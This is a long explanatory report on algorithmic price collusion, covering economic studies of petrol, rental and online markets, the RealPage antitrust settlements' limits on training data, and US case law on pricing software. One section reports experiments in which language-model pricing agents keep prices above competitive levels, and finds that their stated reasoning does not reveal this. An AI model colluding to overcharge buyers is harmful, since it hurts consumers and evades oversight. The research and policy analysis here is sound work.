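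Auditing a single seller leaves its rivals free to keep prices high. Collina and colleagues suggest that regulators who can't audit every seller may do better to include the less profitable ones, since the most profitable seller can sometimes switch to a no-regret strategy without bringing the price down.

Some lawmakers would instead ban communication between algorithms. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that a ban on all implicit exchange of information would also prohibit algorithms that compete. They prove that in some games, which are worst cases rather than models of a particular market, algorithms with no swap regret inevitably learn something useful from each other's behaviour. The paper favours statistical audits, legal protection for algorithms that pass them, and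 closer scrutiny of shared vendors and pooled competitor data. Courts can also restrict the use of pooled data, as in the RealPage case.

### Interventions on language-model sellers

Garra tested three interventions on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, using the two prompts of Fish and colleagues (the first cautious, the second more aggressive). Each combination had seven runs. The figures in brackets show where the price was between the competitive level (0) and the monopoly level (1).

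| Intervention | Average price, first prompt | Average price, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 (0.57) | 1.40 (−0.17) |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 (0.24) | 1.45 (−0.04) |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | 1.51 (0.08) | 1.43 (−0.09) |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 (−0.37) | 1.29 (−0.57) |

The warning lowered prices under the first prompt, but prices in six of the seven runs stayed above the competitive level. Deducting damages was more effective, although nobody told the agents how the deduction worked. The deduction grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, so the regulator would have to know the competitive price to calculate it.

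The third seller had the largest effect, even though its prices centred on the old competitive price of 1.47. Part of the price drop comes from ordinary competition, since a third seller lowers the competitive price to about 1.38. Adding a seller would also be harder than the other interventions, because someone would have to run a real business in the market.

Reading the agents' stated reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found that even the model whose reasoning best matched its behaviour, out of nine, kept prices above the competitive level.

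Damages may have less effect on an agent with an imitation prior than on Garra's sellers, which started without an inherited price record. In the two-seller example, a charge of more than 2.4 a round on the high price makes undercutting worthwhile even against a rival that retaliates forever. But in the single-round version, with a prior of 0.9 on the high price and λ = 4, the same charge only lowers the probability of that price from 0.77 to 0.65. The firm would keep paying damages until it reduced the penalty for departing from the prior, so it has a reason to reduce that penalty.

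## Studies of pricing software in real markets

Economists have studied several markets in which sellers adopted pricing software. Most of these studies compare prices before and after adoption, or between sellers with and without the software. Such comparisons can detect an overcharge that began with the software, but not an earlier one that the software continued. In the two-shop town, the price was 1.70 both before and after the new seller's agent arrived. A before-and-after study would find no effect, although buyers still pay 0.23 more than they would under competition.

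### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report each price change to a public database within a minute. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these reports to study how pricing software affects margins. No public record shows which stations use such software, so the paper infers this from their prices.

In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. A station counted as an adopter of pricing software if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks of each other. Of about 16,000 stations, 3,323 met the test. More than half of them did so in the spring or summer of 2017, around the time when the software reportedly became widely available in Germany.

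A direct comparison showed almost no effect on margins. But stations choose whether to adopt, and adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted, because a head office that supports the software makes adoption more likely for reasons unrelated to a station's local market. They estimated that adoption raised the average margin by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9 percent. Average margins didn't change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In postcodes with two stations, margins rose by 38 percent if both adopted and didn't change if only one did.

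The 38 percent estimate is based on only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes, those where both stations adopted the software. The estimates also changed as the research progressed. The table includes an earlier working paper by Assad and a summary by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), of the accepted paper.

| Version | Average rise in margins | Rise where every station adopted |
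|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | 9% | 28% (two stations) |
| 2021 draft | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| 2023 summary | about 15% | almost 40% (two or three stations) |

By 2023 the researchers had also changed their test for adoption, dropping the size of price changes and adding reactions to oil prices and local weather. In every version, margins in these small markets rise only if every station adopts.

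### Why German margins rose

In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues took this delay as a sign that the algorithms were learning to collude, as the simulated agents of Calvano and colleagues had done. But if those agents had changed prices only as often as petrol stations do, they would have taken around a century to settle on a strategy. The stations' software must have learned much faster or started with information from elsewhere. That information could have come from past records. According to Clark and Ershov, vendors describe algorithms that first train on historical prices, sales and costs, then keep updating as new data arrive.

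If the software had only copied the old price level, margins would not have changed. It is harder to rule out that the software copied how sellers reacted to each other. Once both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to cut its price immediately when its rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The software could have learned this response from a market where sellers already matched each other's prices. In 2015 Shell began promising holders of its loyalty card the lowest price among the ten nearest stations, and two earlier studies found that average petrol prices rose soon afterwards.

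Two findings count against this explanation. Leaving out Shell stations and their direct competitors didn't change the main results. The new reactions also appeared at about the same time as the higher margins, whereas a clone would have shown them from the start. The reactions therefore look more likely to have been newly learned than inherited, though a vendor could have brought in behavior learned from another country's data.

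The results from single-station postcodes help to rule out better forecasting as the cause of the higher margins, because it should have raised margins there too. They don't rule out errors from estimating demand without rivals' prices, because a station without rivals can't make that mistake. The quicker response to price cuts suggests, but doesn't prove, that the software was reacting to rivals.

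No one outside the industry knows whether neighbouring stations bought the same product. A trade magazine reported that software from a2i, a Danish vendor, was available in Germany, but a2i told the researchers it had never been active there. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software stations use.

### American apartments

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, had better information about who used the software. They collected it by hand from industry surveys, press releases and social media, and matched it to annual rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the 37,216 buildings had adopted pricing software. Until 2017, two products of similar size, RealPage's YieldStar and its competitor LRO, shared most of the market. RealPage then bought LRO but at first ran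 the two systems separately.

The first test uses the recession that began in 2008. A landlord who forecasts well cuts rents quickly when demand falls, while landlords who coordinate keep rents higher than their competitors do. In 2009, rents in buildings with the software were about 4 percent lower than in comparable buildings without it. By 2015, during the recovery, rents in buildings with the software were about 3 percent higher, and those buildings had more empty apartments.

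The 2009 result, in which the software lowered rents faster than human managers did, is good evidence that it responded to demand. The result also counts against simple copying, because an agent anchored to pre-recession rents would have lowered them more slowly than the managers.

Either better forecasting or coordination could explain the higher rents of 2015, so Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods where different shares of the apartments used the same pricing software. If the software only improves forecasts, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as that share grows. If its users coordinate, rents should rise while occupancy falls.

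For YieldStar, the estimates imply that moving from almost no local users to full coverage raises users' rents by about 4 percent and lowers their occupancy by 4 percentage points. For LRO, the figures are about 7 percent and 5.6 points. Within these small areas, the local share of the *other* product made no significant difference. However, higher costs in neighbourhoods with many users could produce the same pattern, so this comparison can't establish that the software caused it.

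The last test addresses costs directly. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten metropolitan areas choose between buildings. They used these estimates to calculate the markup a landlord would charge if it maximised its own profit, and the markup if all users of one product maximised their joint profit. If the rent is $1,800 and these markups are $500 and $525, the landlord's cost must be $1,300 assuming it competes, or $1,275 assuming it coordinates. Under the correct assumption, unexplained differences in cost should be unrelated to factors that affect only demand and markups, such as the number of similar buildings nearby.

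For both products, a model in which the product's users maximized their joint profit fitted the data from before the 2017 acquisition better than one in which each user maximized its own. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. For the two years after the acquisition, it couldn't distinguish full coordination among all of RealPage's clients from competition.

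Shared software or shared data explains the division between products better than habits inherited from landlords. If landlords had coordinated before they bought any software, and the software had preserved their habits, there would be no reason for the coordination to stop where one product's client list ended. But Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms and don't claim to know how the coordination arose. They list possibilities including learned collusion, demand models that ignore competitors, price tests that coincide, and code written to maximise joint profit. Their annual data are also too coarse to show whether one building retaliated against another.

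*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper still in preliminary draft, tries to separate collusion from the effects of shared information. Landlords who pool their data know more about demand, which can change rents even if each landlord still competes. The paper works out which costs could explain the observed rents under any possible pattern of information. Rents that no plausible cost can explain would point to a threat of punishment. The method could detect retaliation, but it could not show whether the software had learned it or copied it.

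### The cost to renters

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $25 a month, or 1.4 percent, to the rent of an apartment priced with the software in 2019. They put the national total at $1.5 billion a year, but their monthly figure of $105 million comes to about $1.26 billion a year. If all of RealPage's clients had coordinated after the acquisition, the increase would have been $53 a month. Both estimates leave out landlords without the software, who would probably have raised their rents too.

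In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a higher cost, averaging $70 a month for affected renters and totaling $3.8 billion in 2023. The estimate covers only the harm from coordination and doesn't subtract any benefit from better forecasting.

The method accounts for much of the difference. As the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) explains, the economists took two figures from an earlier draft by Calder-Wang and Kim. A single building that raises its rent by 1 percent loses 4.79 percent of its demand, but if all the buildings raise their rents together, they lose only 1.93 percent. The economists assumed that the loss for users of the software falls between these figures and gets closer to 1.93 percent as the software's share of the market grows.

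With a share of 25 percent, the loss would be 4.08 percent, and the textbook formula for a profit-maximising price then gives a rent increase of 4.9 percent. Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised the two input figures to about 3.3 and 1.3, which would raise the rent increase to more than 8 percent. Their full model, which accounts for which buildings compete, gives an increase of 1.4 percent, or 3 percent if all of RealPage's clients coordinate. The $70 estimate therefore deserves less weight than the $25 one, and it is not evidence of coordination because the calculation assumes coordination.

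### Online retailers and Amazon

Pricing software can raise prices without collusion when some sellers change their prices more often than others. Brown and MacKay show this in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, which draws on data from online retailers. In their model, firms update prices at different speeds and commit to rules for responding to rivals, and prices can exceed the usual competitive level.

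The earlier market, in which each shop sells 10 − 2p + r units and has no costs, gives an example. Suppose shop A reprices every hour and always picks its best reply, while shop B sets its price once a week. B knows that A will partly match a price rise, so raising its price loses it fewer customers than if A's price stayed fixed. B's best price is 3.57, and A responds with 3.39. Both prices are above the competitive 3.33, and both shops earn more than at that price, though A earns more than B.

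Brown and MacKay's simulations suggest that differences in pricing speed raise markups in the market they studied, especially for the fastest firms, even when no firm punishes or copies another. But the simulations compare models rather than prices before and after adoption. In Germany, differences in speed probably weren't the main cause of higher margins at petrol stations, since margins didn't rise when only one of two competing stations adopted pricing software.

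Much of the pricing software on Amazon follows fixed rules, such as "match the lowest rival", and doesn't learn. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a study of online sellers by Musolff (2022), who found that such rules can also raise prices. Whoever wrote the rule decided how the software reacts to rivals. But an agent trained on the resulting prices could learn to react in the same way, even if its developer had never seen the rule.

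The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, sued Amazon in September 2023, partly over Amazon's own pricing. According to the FTC, an Amazon algorithm called Project Nessie predicted which price rises other online stores would follow. Amazon allegedly raised those prices, kept them high once the other stores had followed, and gained more than $1 billion.

Amazon says the FTC has mischaracterised Nessie, and that the tool was meant to stop automatic price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. The company says it ran the project for a few years on some products and scrapped it because it didn't work as intended. A judge allowed the FTC's case to proceed in 2024, and the trial was due to begin in February 2027, so no court has yet decided which account is right.

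The two-shop market shows why such predictions would be valuable. If one shop raises its price from the competitive level to 1.70, its profit rises from 0.223 to 0.304 when the other follows, but falls to 0.185 when the other stays at the competitive price. The increase therefore raises average profit if the chance of being followed is above roughly one in three. A firm that can predict its rival's response can limit its price increases to those the rival will match.

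According to the FTC, Nessie took advantage of a habit that other stores already had. If so, it was a model of observed sellers that Amazon used to predict their behavior rather than imitate it. The FTC also alleges that Amazon repeatedly switched Nessie off and on. If it did, the dates could be used to test for lock-in. Prices that fell soon after each shutdown would have depended on the algorithm, while prices that stayed high even after sellers had tried lower ones would suggest lock-in.

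### How to recognise an inherited price

Collusion among bidders in an auction would show up as low bids. But Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, points out that three types of algorithm can produce identical bidding data: one that explores too little, one that rations its budget and one that punishes rivals. Knowing which type is bidding matters because a change in auction rules that raises revenue with one type can lower it with another.

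For pricing software, the possible causes should differ more clearly if researchers can see what happened before adoption and after retraining:

| Cause of high prices | Before adoption | After adoption | After all sellers retrain on records from a competitive period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited conduct | Prices already high | Little change | Prices fall |
| Newly learned collusion | Prices lower | Prices rise, probably after a delay | Prices fall, then rise again |
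| Shared data or software | Prices lower | Prices rise as more rivals join | Prices stay high while the sharing continues |
| Better forecasting | Prices slow to follow demand | Prices rise in booms and fall in slumps | Forecasts get worse if the records are old |

These are predictions, and real cases may mix them. For example, an agent could copy a high price from its training data and then learn on its own how to maintain it.

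Researchers could also compare copies of the same software trained on data from different periods. Suppose two groups of German stations installed the software in the same month, but one group's copy was trained on records from before Shell's 2015 guarantee and the other's on later records. If the second group charged more from the first day in otherwise similar markets, the training records would probably explain the difference. If the gap then closed within months, the effect was temporary. Price records go back to 2014, although stations reported differently in the first two years. Researchers would also need the vendors' training dates, which aren't public.

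UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes research by the economist David Byrne on seven years of petrol prices in Melbourne. Large retailers used a private data-sharing platform to coordinate their prices, and margins rose by about 30 percent. A pricing agent trained on the later years would start from those higher margins. A study that compared prices just before and just after the agent's arrival would miss the overcharge, but a comparison with prices from before the coordination began would reveal it.

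Where no such records exist, researchers need an estimate of the competitive price that doesn't rely on the market's own history. The method that Calder-Wang and Kim used on landlords with the software could supply one. Researchers could apply it to the same buildings in the years before the landlords adopted the software. This would show whether rents already fit a model of joint profit maximization better than a model of competition. If they did, the software may have carried over at least part of the overcharge from those earlier rents.

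## The RealPage judgments and what they say about training data

RealPage, whose rental software Calder-Wang and Kim studied, now operates under a court judgment that regulates how it trains its pricing models. The judgment ended the federal government's case against the company, *United States v. RealPage*. It sets looser rules for model training (building a model from data) than for runtime operation (using the finished model to recommend a rent), so old conduct could still influence new rents through the training data.

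### What the government alleged

The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how two RealPage products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management (AIRM), drew on confidential records from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The software used these records to recommend a rent for each floor plan, a group of similar apartments in one building.

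In its complaint, the government alleged that RealPage and the landlords unlawfully agreed to share this information. It also alleged that landlords who agreed to use the software as designed were agreeing to align their pricing, and that both sides knew it. The government further alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings, and that RealPage's store of confidential data kept other software vendors from competing with it.

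Some of the alleged alignment came from rules called guardrails, which overrode the model's usual recommendation. One guardrail set a floor and a ceiling from competitors' rents. The software didn't recommend rents below the floor, but it could go above the ceiling. For example, if competitors charged between $1,700 and $2,000, the software would recommend $1,700 even when weak demand made $1,600 the most profitable rent. It could still recommend $2,100 when strong demand made that the most profitable rent.

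If a rule kept every building from charging less than its cheapest competitor, the lowest rent in the area could rise but never fall. The rule could preserve an old overcharge even if no model had learned it.

### Settlements without a trial

RealPage and the Justice Department agreed in November 2025 to settle without a trial, and RealPage admitted nothing under the department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that RealPage's lawyer denied any wrongdoing and said the government had agreed to "bless the legality" of the company's product changes. Common Dreams reported that RealPage also pointed out that it paid no financial penalty.

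A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 18 May 2026; Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 19 May 2026). The terms that the news service MLex summarised match the main ones in the November proposal. RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic data at runtime and stop training its models on active leases.

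The proposal set a seven-year term, which the government could end after four years. It also provided for a monitor, initially for three years, and let the government inspect RealPage's code and its documents on how the software is trained.

Renters had filed their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023. Those cases also ended in settlements. A federal court in Tennessee approved them, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The $359.9 million fund is roughly a quarter of what Calder-Wang and Kim estimate coordination cost renters in a single year.

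The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right (Angeion Group's official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). So neither case established whether the software raised rents.

### What RealPage may use for training

AIRM relies on three models. AI Demand predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a given building. AI Supply I and AI Supply II both predict whether a tenant will renew an expiring lease. The software uses AI Supply I before the landlord approves a renewal offer and AI Supply II afterward. At runtime, it combines these predictions with other inputs to estimate supply and demand in the building.

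None of the three models predicts what rent a landlord would charge, so none is a behaviour clone. If the models perpetuate past conduct, they do so through what they have learned about renters.

The judgment restricts the nonpublic data in these models by age, content and geography. Data from other landlords must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases. RealPage may treat a copy of its database as free of active leases once the copy is 16 months old. The Justice Department reasoned that this would exclude virtually all active leases, because only about 7 percent of leases run longer than 12 months.

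RealPage may not train AI Demand or AI Supply I on other landlords' nonpublic rents, even old ones, or use those rents to calculate a market rent or rank a building against its competitors. AI Supply II is the exception because it has to learn how tenants respond to renewal offers, which are private.

Geographic limits restrict what the models can learn about local markets from nonpublic data. Without these limits, a model could learn that renters in one Dallas suburb tolerate steep increases. The three current models are allowed to distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, so they could learn only what is typical of Texas. Future models trained on nonpublic data are not allowed to distinguish between any places within the country. The government accepted state-level variables in the current models because states tend to be larger than the largest local market in its complaint.

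| Type of data | Model training | Runtime operation |
|---|---|---|
| Other landlords' nonpublic data, except rents | Allowed if at least 12 months old and not from active leases | Prohibited, with two exceptions |
| Other landlords' nonpublic rents | Allowed only for AI Supply II, with the same age limits | Prohibited, with the same two exceptions |
| Nonpublic data that a landlord enters about a competitor | Prohibited | Prohibited in other landlords' recommendations |
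| Public data, including asking rents | Allowed at any age | Allowed |

RealPage also had to retrain its models on data that meet these rules. The deadline was 180 days after the court entered an interim order that accompanied the proposal.

### Stricter rules at runtime

According to the Justice Department, a recommendation at runtime should depend only on public data and the owner's own nonpublic data, with two exceptions. The first covers surveys of competitors that RealPage conducted before 30 September 2024. The second applies to buildings with less than two years of records. If the owner has no comparable building, RealPage may fill the gap with nonpublic data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area.

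A new building with no records is much like the new seller in the two-shop town. The exception keeps it from copying its local competitors' confidential records, but it could still import an overcharge from another city. The paragraph on borrowed data does not set a minimum age for that data.

Two buildings with different owners in the same metropolitan area may not borrow the same data or use the same synthetic curve, a supply or demand curve that RealPage has constructed without transaction data. These rules come close to banning RealPage from giving local competitors the same starting point. But the judgment lets RealPage supply all its clients with the same three trained models.

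The judgment also changes the guardrails. If the software can recommend rents above the ceiling, it must let the landlord allow rents below the floor to the same extent. In the earlier example, a landlord who allows rents 5 percent above the ceiling, up to $2,100, must be able to allow rents 5 percent below the floor, down to $1,615. RealPage can no longer base the floor on competitors' nonpublic rents, but it can still use their public asking rents.

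Public data include asking rents, advertised discounts and available apartments, whether listed on a website or shared by a landlord with a prospective renter. The judgment sets no age or geographic limit on public data as such, so a vendor under the same rules could train a behaviour clone on yesterday's asking rents in one neighbourhood. The agent in the two-shop town learned from posted prices, so these rules would probably not have affected it.

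### Whether a year is long enough

The 12-month rule keeps landlords from learning what their competitors charge now, but a new model can still be trained on data that reflects past conduct. At first, the rule even makes training data more likely to come from the years in dispute.

The judgment lets RealPage train models on other landlords' nonpublic records only once they are at least a year old, and it sets no maximum age. A model retrained in May 2026 could therefore use such records only up to May 2025. Any from the six years before that would fall within the period covered by the renters' settlements, which apply to rent paid from October 2018 to November 2025. The first records created entirely under the new rules will not be a year old until about mid-2027, and RealPage may still use older records after that.

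The settlement period only defines which renters could claim, so it doesn't prove that landlords aligned their rents throughout. But if the aim were to keep the models from learning from the landlords' past conduct, a start date for the training data would work better than a minimum age, because it would limit RealPage to records made after the landlords had stopped sharing data.

How much the old records matter depends on what each model learns from them. AI Demand and AI Supply I are not allowed to use competitors' nonpublic rents, so they can't learn the old rent level from that data. AI Supply II is allowed to use it, and could have the error that arises when a demand model leaves out rivals' prices.

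Suppose a landlord expects to earn 5 percent less than the current rent if a tenant leaves. A tenant offered the current rent has a 70 percent chance of renewing. Each 1 percent increase lowers that chance by 5 percentage points if other landlords don't change their rents, but by 4 points if they raise theirs by the same amount. Landlords who each maximise their own profit would then raise rents by 5 percent.

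If the training data come from years when landlords always raised rents together, the model estimates only the 4-point effect. That estimate supports an increase of 6.25 percent, which would maximise the landlords' joint profit. Using older data doesn't correct the error, because ten-year-old records would produce the same estimate as one-year-old records if landlords moved together in both periods.

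The real model may not make this error. In a nationwide dataset, many landlords probably raised rents when their neighbours didn't, which would help the model separate the two effects. RealPage could also add competitors' public asking rents to the model. But asking rents leave out private discounts, and a model that can't distinguish areas smaller than a state may have trouble matching a building with its local competitors.

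Past rents can also influence new recommendations through a landlord's own records. At runtime, the software may use a building's entire lease history, including rents from the years in dispute. One guardrail also limits how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's, but this alone wouldn't preserve an overcharge for long. With a limit of 1 percent a day, the software could remove a 5 percent overcharge in five days, provided its demand estimates supported the lower rent.

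### Objections to the settlement

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, doubted in its comments on the proposed judgment that limits on data would be enough. It argued that competitors can coordinate through shared pricing rules even if they share no confidential data. For example, if RealPage recommended a 20 percent increase to every client in a market, each landlord could safely raise rents by 10 percent, knowing its competitors had probably received similar advice.

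Landlords in this example never accept the recommendation, but it still raises their rents. The Institute therefore considers the gap between recommended and actual rents more informative than the acceptance rate. The judgment bars RealPage from rewarding landlords who accept recommendations or hindering those who reject them. That makes undercutting easier, but a landlord may not want to undercut its competitors if it expects them all to follow the same advice. Simulations by Luo and colleagues give this concern some support, since agents that had trained together kept prices high with little or no further learning.

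The Institute also objected that RealPage could combine year-old nonpublic data with recent, local public data, such as the property website Zillow's monthly rent figures. The judgment's wording seems to rule out part of this, because a model trained on other landlords' nonpublic data must not identify local effects, whichever data reveal them. RealPage could still train a separate model on local public data alone, or use those data at runtime. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, quoted by Common Dreams, says that fixing prices based on public data is still price fixing.

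Another objection concerns nonpublic information that a landlord collects about its competitors and enters into the software. The Institute believed that RealPage could use such data both for training and at runtime, but the Justice Department's proposed judgment prohibits training on them, whatever their age. The concern is better founded at runtime. The judgment would bar RealPage from providing the data to other landlords, but it doesn't clearly prevent the software from using them in recommendations to the landlord who entered them, even though the department describes recommendations as using only the owner's nonpublic data and public data.

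The Institute found a more serious ambiguity in the definition of an "unaffiliated property". On one reading, the runtime ban would cover only buildings that don't use RealPage's pricing software, so RealPage could keep pooling all its clients' current data. The Institute thought other parts of the text supported the stricter reading, as does the department's description. But the Institute feared RealPage would choose whichever reading suited it. As a warning, it cited a 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster that the government considered clear but later asked a court to clarify and strengthen.

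The Justice Department received eight public comments on the proposed judgment and stood by it in its *Response to Public Comments* (Federal Register, 8 May 2026, 91 FR 25373). The department had already argued that settling avoided the time, expense and uncertainty of a trial. It had also described the limits on data as specific to the rental industry and the facts of this case, so they don't establish that 12 months is a safe age for training data in other markets. The Institute nevertheless expected other vendors to treat the settlement as a guide to what the law permits.

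The Institute's request that the government keep tracking rents after the settlement matters most for inherited prices. The monitor checks whether RealPage follows the rules, not whether rents are competitive, so RealPage could comply fully while rents stay at a level landlords reached years earlier. The government may seek further relief within five years if it decides that the judgment has failed to redress the alleged violations, but it would need evidence of what rents would have been under competition.

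### Stricter terms for landlords

The government's settlements with some landlords restrict training more tightly. Cortland may not train its own pricing software on other landlords' nonpublic data. Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, agreed to a similar ban in July 2026. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on that settlement describes the ban as covering both training and runtime, with no exception for old data.

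Willow Bridge manages apartments for many owners, some of whom compete with each other, so the proposed judgment also prevents it from pooling the owners' rent or occupancy data in its own software, RaMI. If it buys software from a vendor instead, the algorithm must not have been trained on data from outside Willow Bridge. The vendor must certify this, or Willow Bridge must accept a monitor.

Read literally, these terms would rule out RealPage's software, whose models may still be trained on other landlords' year-old records. But RealPage may fall under separate terms, since the government's description of a similar settlement with another manager, Pinnacle, refers to certification for "a non-RealPage revenue management product".

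The government filed the Pinnacle settlement on 4 September 2026. It includes the same ban on vendors' algorithms that have learned from other companies' data, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Pinnacle. Under an accompanying agreement, Pinnacle must follow the terms while the court decides whether to approve them.

Two other landlords, Greystar and LivCor, settled with both the federal government and a group of states. On 2 March 2026, the court entered the federal judgment against Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units. Greystar also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reported. LivCor reached a proposed federal settlement in December 2025 and a separate $7 million settlement with nine states, which a judge approved in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*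 (2026).

Even the stricter terms let landlords use some market data. Under the proposed Willow Bridge judgment, data don't count as nonpublic merely because a company sells them by subscription (Justice Department, 2026). Willow Bridge could therefore train its software on a commercial dataset of asking rents.

RealPage can also train on each owner's own history. If landlords did align their rents, those records include the aligned rents. A model trained on a single owner's past could continue the overcharge without using a competitor's data, so a ban on sharing data doesn't address this. If neighbouring landlords did the same, rents could stay high across the area.

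## Who is legally responsible

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US federal law against price-fixing, covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so it applies only if two or more parties have agreed on something. A landlord whose software learned inflated rents from the landlord's own records has shared nothing with its competitors, so it usually has not broken Section 1, however much its tenants overpay. In cases about hotels that used the same pricing software, one federal appeals court ruled for the hotels and another ruled for their guests.

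### Why the law requires an agreement

Every contract restrains trade in some way, so the Supreme Court reads Section 1 as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. Price-fixing between competitors is illegal per se, which means courts don't examine its effects. They judge most other restraints by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

An agreement can be unspoken. Courts look for a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and both phrases appear in the Third Circuit's ruling for the guests in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). But sellers who independently make the same choice have not agreed, even if each knows what the others are doing. If the owners of the two shops agreed by phone to charge 1.50, they would break the law, even though that price is barely above the competitive level. They could lawfully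 charge the monopoly price of 1.92 if each decided independently that undercutting would only start a price war.

Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave the classic defence of this rule in 1962. He argued that any sensible seller considers how its rivals will react, and a court could hardly order it to stop. A court that instead ordered the seller to charge less would become a price regulator.

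Conspirators rarely leave written proof, so plaintiffs can rely on circumstantial evidence. They must show parallel conduct and "plus factors" that point to an agreement. The Third Circuit lists three: a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. The first two may prove little when a market has few sellers, because they have reasons to keep prices high even without an agreement.

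Lawyers call it a hub-and-spoke conspiracy when competitors coordinate through a common partner. The partner is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and the agreement between the competitors is the rim. Without a rim, there are only separate contracts between the hub and each competitor. The distinction matters because buyers who prove a conspiracy can recover three times the overcharge. Each conspirator is liable for the full amount, so a vendor acting as the hub could owe far more than it earned in fees.

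### Two rulings on the same software

Both cases concern software that Cendyn supplies to casino-hotels. The software forecasts demand and recommends room rates, and hotels can have those rates uploaded automatically.

In the Ninth Circuit case *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), hotel guests on the Las Vegas Strip claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use Cendyn's software and follow its recommendations. The trial court dismissed that claim, and the guests gave up their appeal on it. They had also claimed that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised prices.

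On 15 August 2025, the court also affirmed the dismissal of the second claim. Each licence required Cendyn to provide software and the hotel to pay for it, but didn't limit how the hotel priced its rooms or reduce its incentive to compete. The judges compared the hotels to businesses that hire the same market research firm. Even if each hotel knew its competitors used the software, that didn't amount to an agreement.

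The Atlantic City hotel guests in *Cornish-Adebiyi* kept their hub-and-spoke claim. They alleged that Cendyn combined the hotels' current, confidential price and occupancy data, and that each hotel knew its competitors were supplying the same data.

| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences together raised prices | Hotels agreed to fix prices through Cendyn |
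| Use of competitors' confidential data | No allegation | Alleged, in real time |
| Recommendations followed | 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90%, according to Cendyn |
| Overriding a recommendation | Staff needed permission | Allegedly for extreme circumstances only, and Cendyn scored hotels on their overrides |
| Period in which hotels adopted the software | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
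| Result | Dismissal affirmed | Dismissal reversed |

The pooling of data and the surviving claim of an agreement can explain the different results, but the acceptance rate can't, because it was the same in both cases. The Ninth Circuit noted that its analysis might have changed if the Las Vegas guests had alleged that Cendyn shared confidential information among the hotels.

The Third Circuit also relied on how the Atlantic City hotels behaved. Between 2017 and 2019, their occupancy allegedly fell 8 percent while room revenue rose about 22 percent. In 2022, they allegedly rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019, at prices 25 percent higher. A casino-hotel with empty rooms has a strong reason to cut its rates, since guests also gamble. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for hotels keeping rates up in these conditions.

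Economists could suggest other explanations. As Baek and colleagues showed, firms whose demand models leave out rivals' prices can all end up overcharging without any agreement. Software designed to maximise room revenue might also fail to account for what an empty room costs the casino. The court didn't have to rule these explanations out, because at this stage judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and ask only whether an agreement is plausible. It made no finding on how the software works. The guests still have to prove that Cendyn pooled the data, and the trial judge had concluded that the same complaint didn't even allege this.

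### Whether the rulings conflict

Mayer Brown's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing After Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) suggests that the two decisions may be compatible, since only one complaint alleged that competitors pooled data. Holland & Knight (2026) similarly sees an emerging consensus that claims can survive if they allege that competitors pooled sensitive nonpublic data and fail if they don't. By contrast, *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that the Supreme Court will intervene.

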